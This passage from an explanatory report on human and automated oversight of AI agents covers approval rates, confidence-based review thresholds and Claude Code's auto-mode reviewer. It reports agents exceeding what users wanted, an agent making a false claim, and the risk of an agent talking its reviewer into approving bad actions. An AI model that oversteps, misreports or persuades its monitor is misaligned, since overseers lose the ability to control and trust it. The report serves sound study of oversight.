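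Experienced users approve fewer actions individually. In a 2026 Anthropic study, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Blockchain News reports over 40% for users who have completed 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A likely reason is that someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one without interrupting.

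Growing trust may not fully explain this. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text, notes that manual approval is the default, so some users may be changing the setting to suit themselves. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten.

Anthropic found that its own staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Results can therefore improve while people intervene less, but the figures don't show how many errors people missed. Programmers can also undo most changes to their files, while a grid operator who lets an agent switch equipment may not be able to undo the effects. Programmers' reviewing habits are therefore a poor model for a control room.

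### Why equally accurate agents need different amounts of review

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured how much human review different agents need to reach the same reliability. They gave 16 agent systems 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent searched the record and gave an answer with a stated confidence. A simple rule accepted answers above a confidence threshold and sent the rest to a person. Reliability under this rule is:

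R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the share of answers accepted without review, a is the accuracy of those answers, and h is the share of reviewed cases that the person gets right. The researchers chose each agent's threshold using half the cases and tested it on the other half. An agent passed if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability was at least 76%.

GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of the first half correctly, and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. To pass, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6%. At ten minutes per review, that is a difference of 16 hours for every 1,000 cases.

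Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence was a better guide to which answers were wrong. It gave a random correct answer more confidence than a random wrong one 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4. According to the formula, about 84% of the Sonnet 5 answers that the rule accepted without review were right, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4.

The researchers assumed that human reviewers get 90% of cases right (h = 0.9), without measuring this. Sonnet 5 would still have passed with reviewers who were right 67.7% of the time, but GPT-5.4 needed 80.5%. The doctors in Pakistan who received altered AI advice scored 73%, though on different cases. Reviewers that accurate would have been enough for Sonnet 5 but not for GPT-5.4.

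A better confidence signal doesn't always mean less review. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was a better guide to whether it was right, yet a person had to review 61.9% of Qwen's cases and 33.9% of MiniMax's to meet the target. Agents tend to repeat a few confidence values, which limits the possible review thresholds, and Qwen's nearest usable threshold was stricter than the target required. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different values and could meet the target only if a person reviewed every case.

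A reliability of 76% is also far too low for most control-room decisions. When Chatrath and colleagues raised the target to 85%, every agent needed human review of more than 90% of cases. This is partly because their method set thresholds five points above the target and so required 90%, the same as the reviewers' assumed accuracy. An organisation can use the method with its own cases, but it should measure its reviewers' accuracy first.

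### Summaries and automated reviewers

An agent's session may produce 150 log entries. At 20 seconds each, reading them takes 50 minutes, while reading a summary takes one or two. But if the agent has noted the wrong temperature, its summary will repeat the error, and so will a summary written by a second language model from the agent's notes alone.

Ordinary software can produce part of the summary directly from the log, such as lists of failed tool calls, changed files and refused requests. Every other claim should cite the log entry that supports it. The operator can then check a few claims at random, along with any that would change the decision. As with alarm summaries, someone still has to read a whole log occasionally to find omissions.

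An automated reviewer can check every action, which no operator has time to do. Claude Code's "auto mode" uses one in place of approval requests. The mode lets the agent read files and edit the user's project freely, and sends most other actions to a second language model before they take effect. A quick first check flags suspicious actions, and a slower one rechecks them. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff, the first check alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%.

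However, the full system missed more errors than the first check. Of the 52 real cases in the tests where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the first check missed 6.6% and the full system missed 17%. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. It could be higher for errors that nobody noticed, because the cases came only from actions that staff had refused or someone had flagged later. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" some code doesn't give permission to overwrite its history.

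Anthropic hides the agent's explanations and the results of its tools from this reviewer, partly so that the agent can't talk it into approving a bad action. Showing them to the reviewer made it worse at catching actions that went too far. But a reviewer that sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions can't check facts. It couldn't have caught the false claim about npm, because it would have seen neither the claim nor the source code. To check whether an agent's conclusions are true, an operator needs a different reviewer that reads the original evidence.

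Even then, the reviewer may share the agent's errors. Wang and colleagues recorded incorrect verification in 44 of their 95 runs. Some verifiers accepted invented facts, some reached the same wrong decision from the same information, and some approved a correct solution to the wrong task. If an agent gets 10 of 100 tasks wrong and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors, two remain. But if six of the ten errors come from a faulty task description that the reviewer also receives, the reviewer may miss all six and catch 80% of the other four, leaving about seven. Giving the reviewer the operator's original request instead of the agent's version of it removes one source of shared error.

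Operators can test an automated reviewer on recorded sessions with known errors, including false claims that produced no error message. They also need to check a random sample of the sessions it passed, as with the transformers that the classifier didn't flag. If they check 60 of these sessions and find no errors, up to 5% of all passed sessions could still contain errors, by the rule of three.
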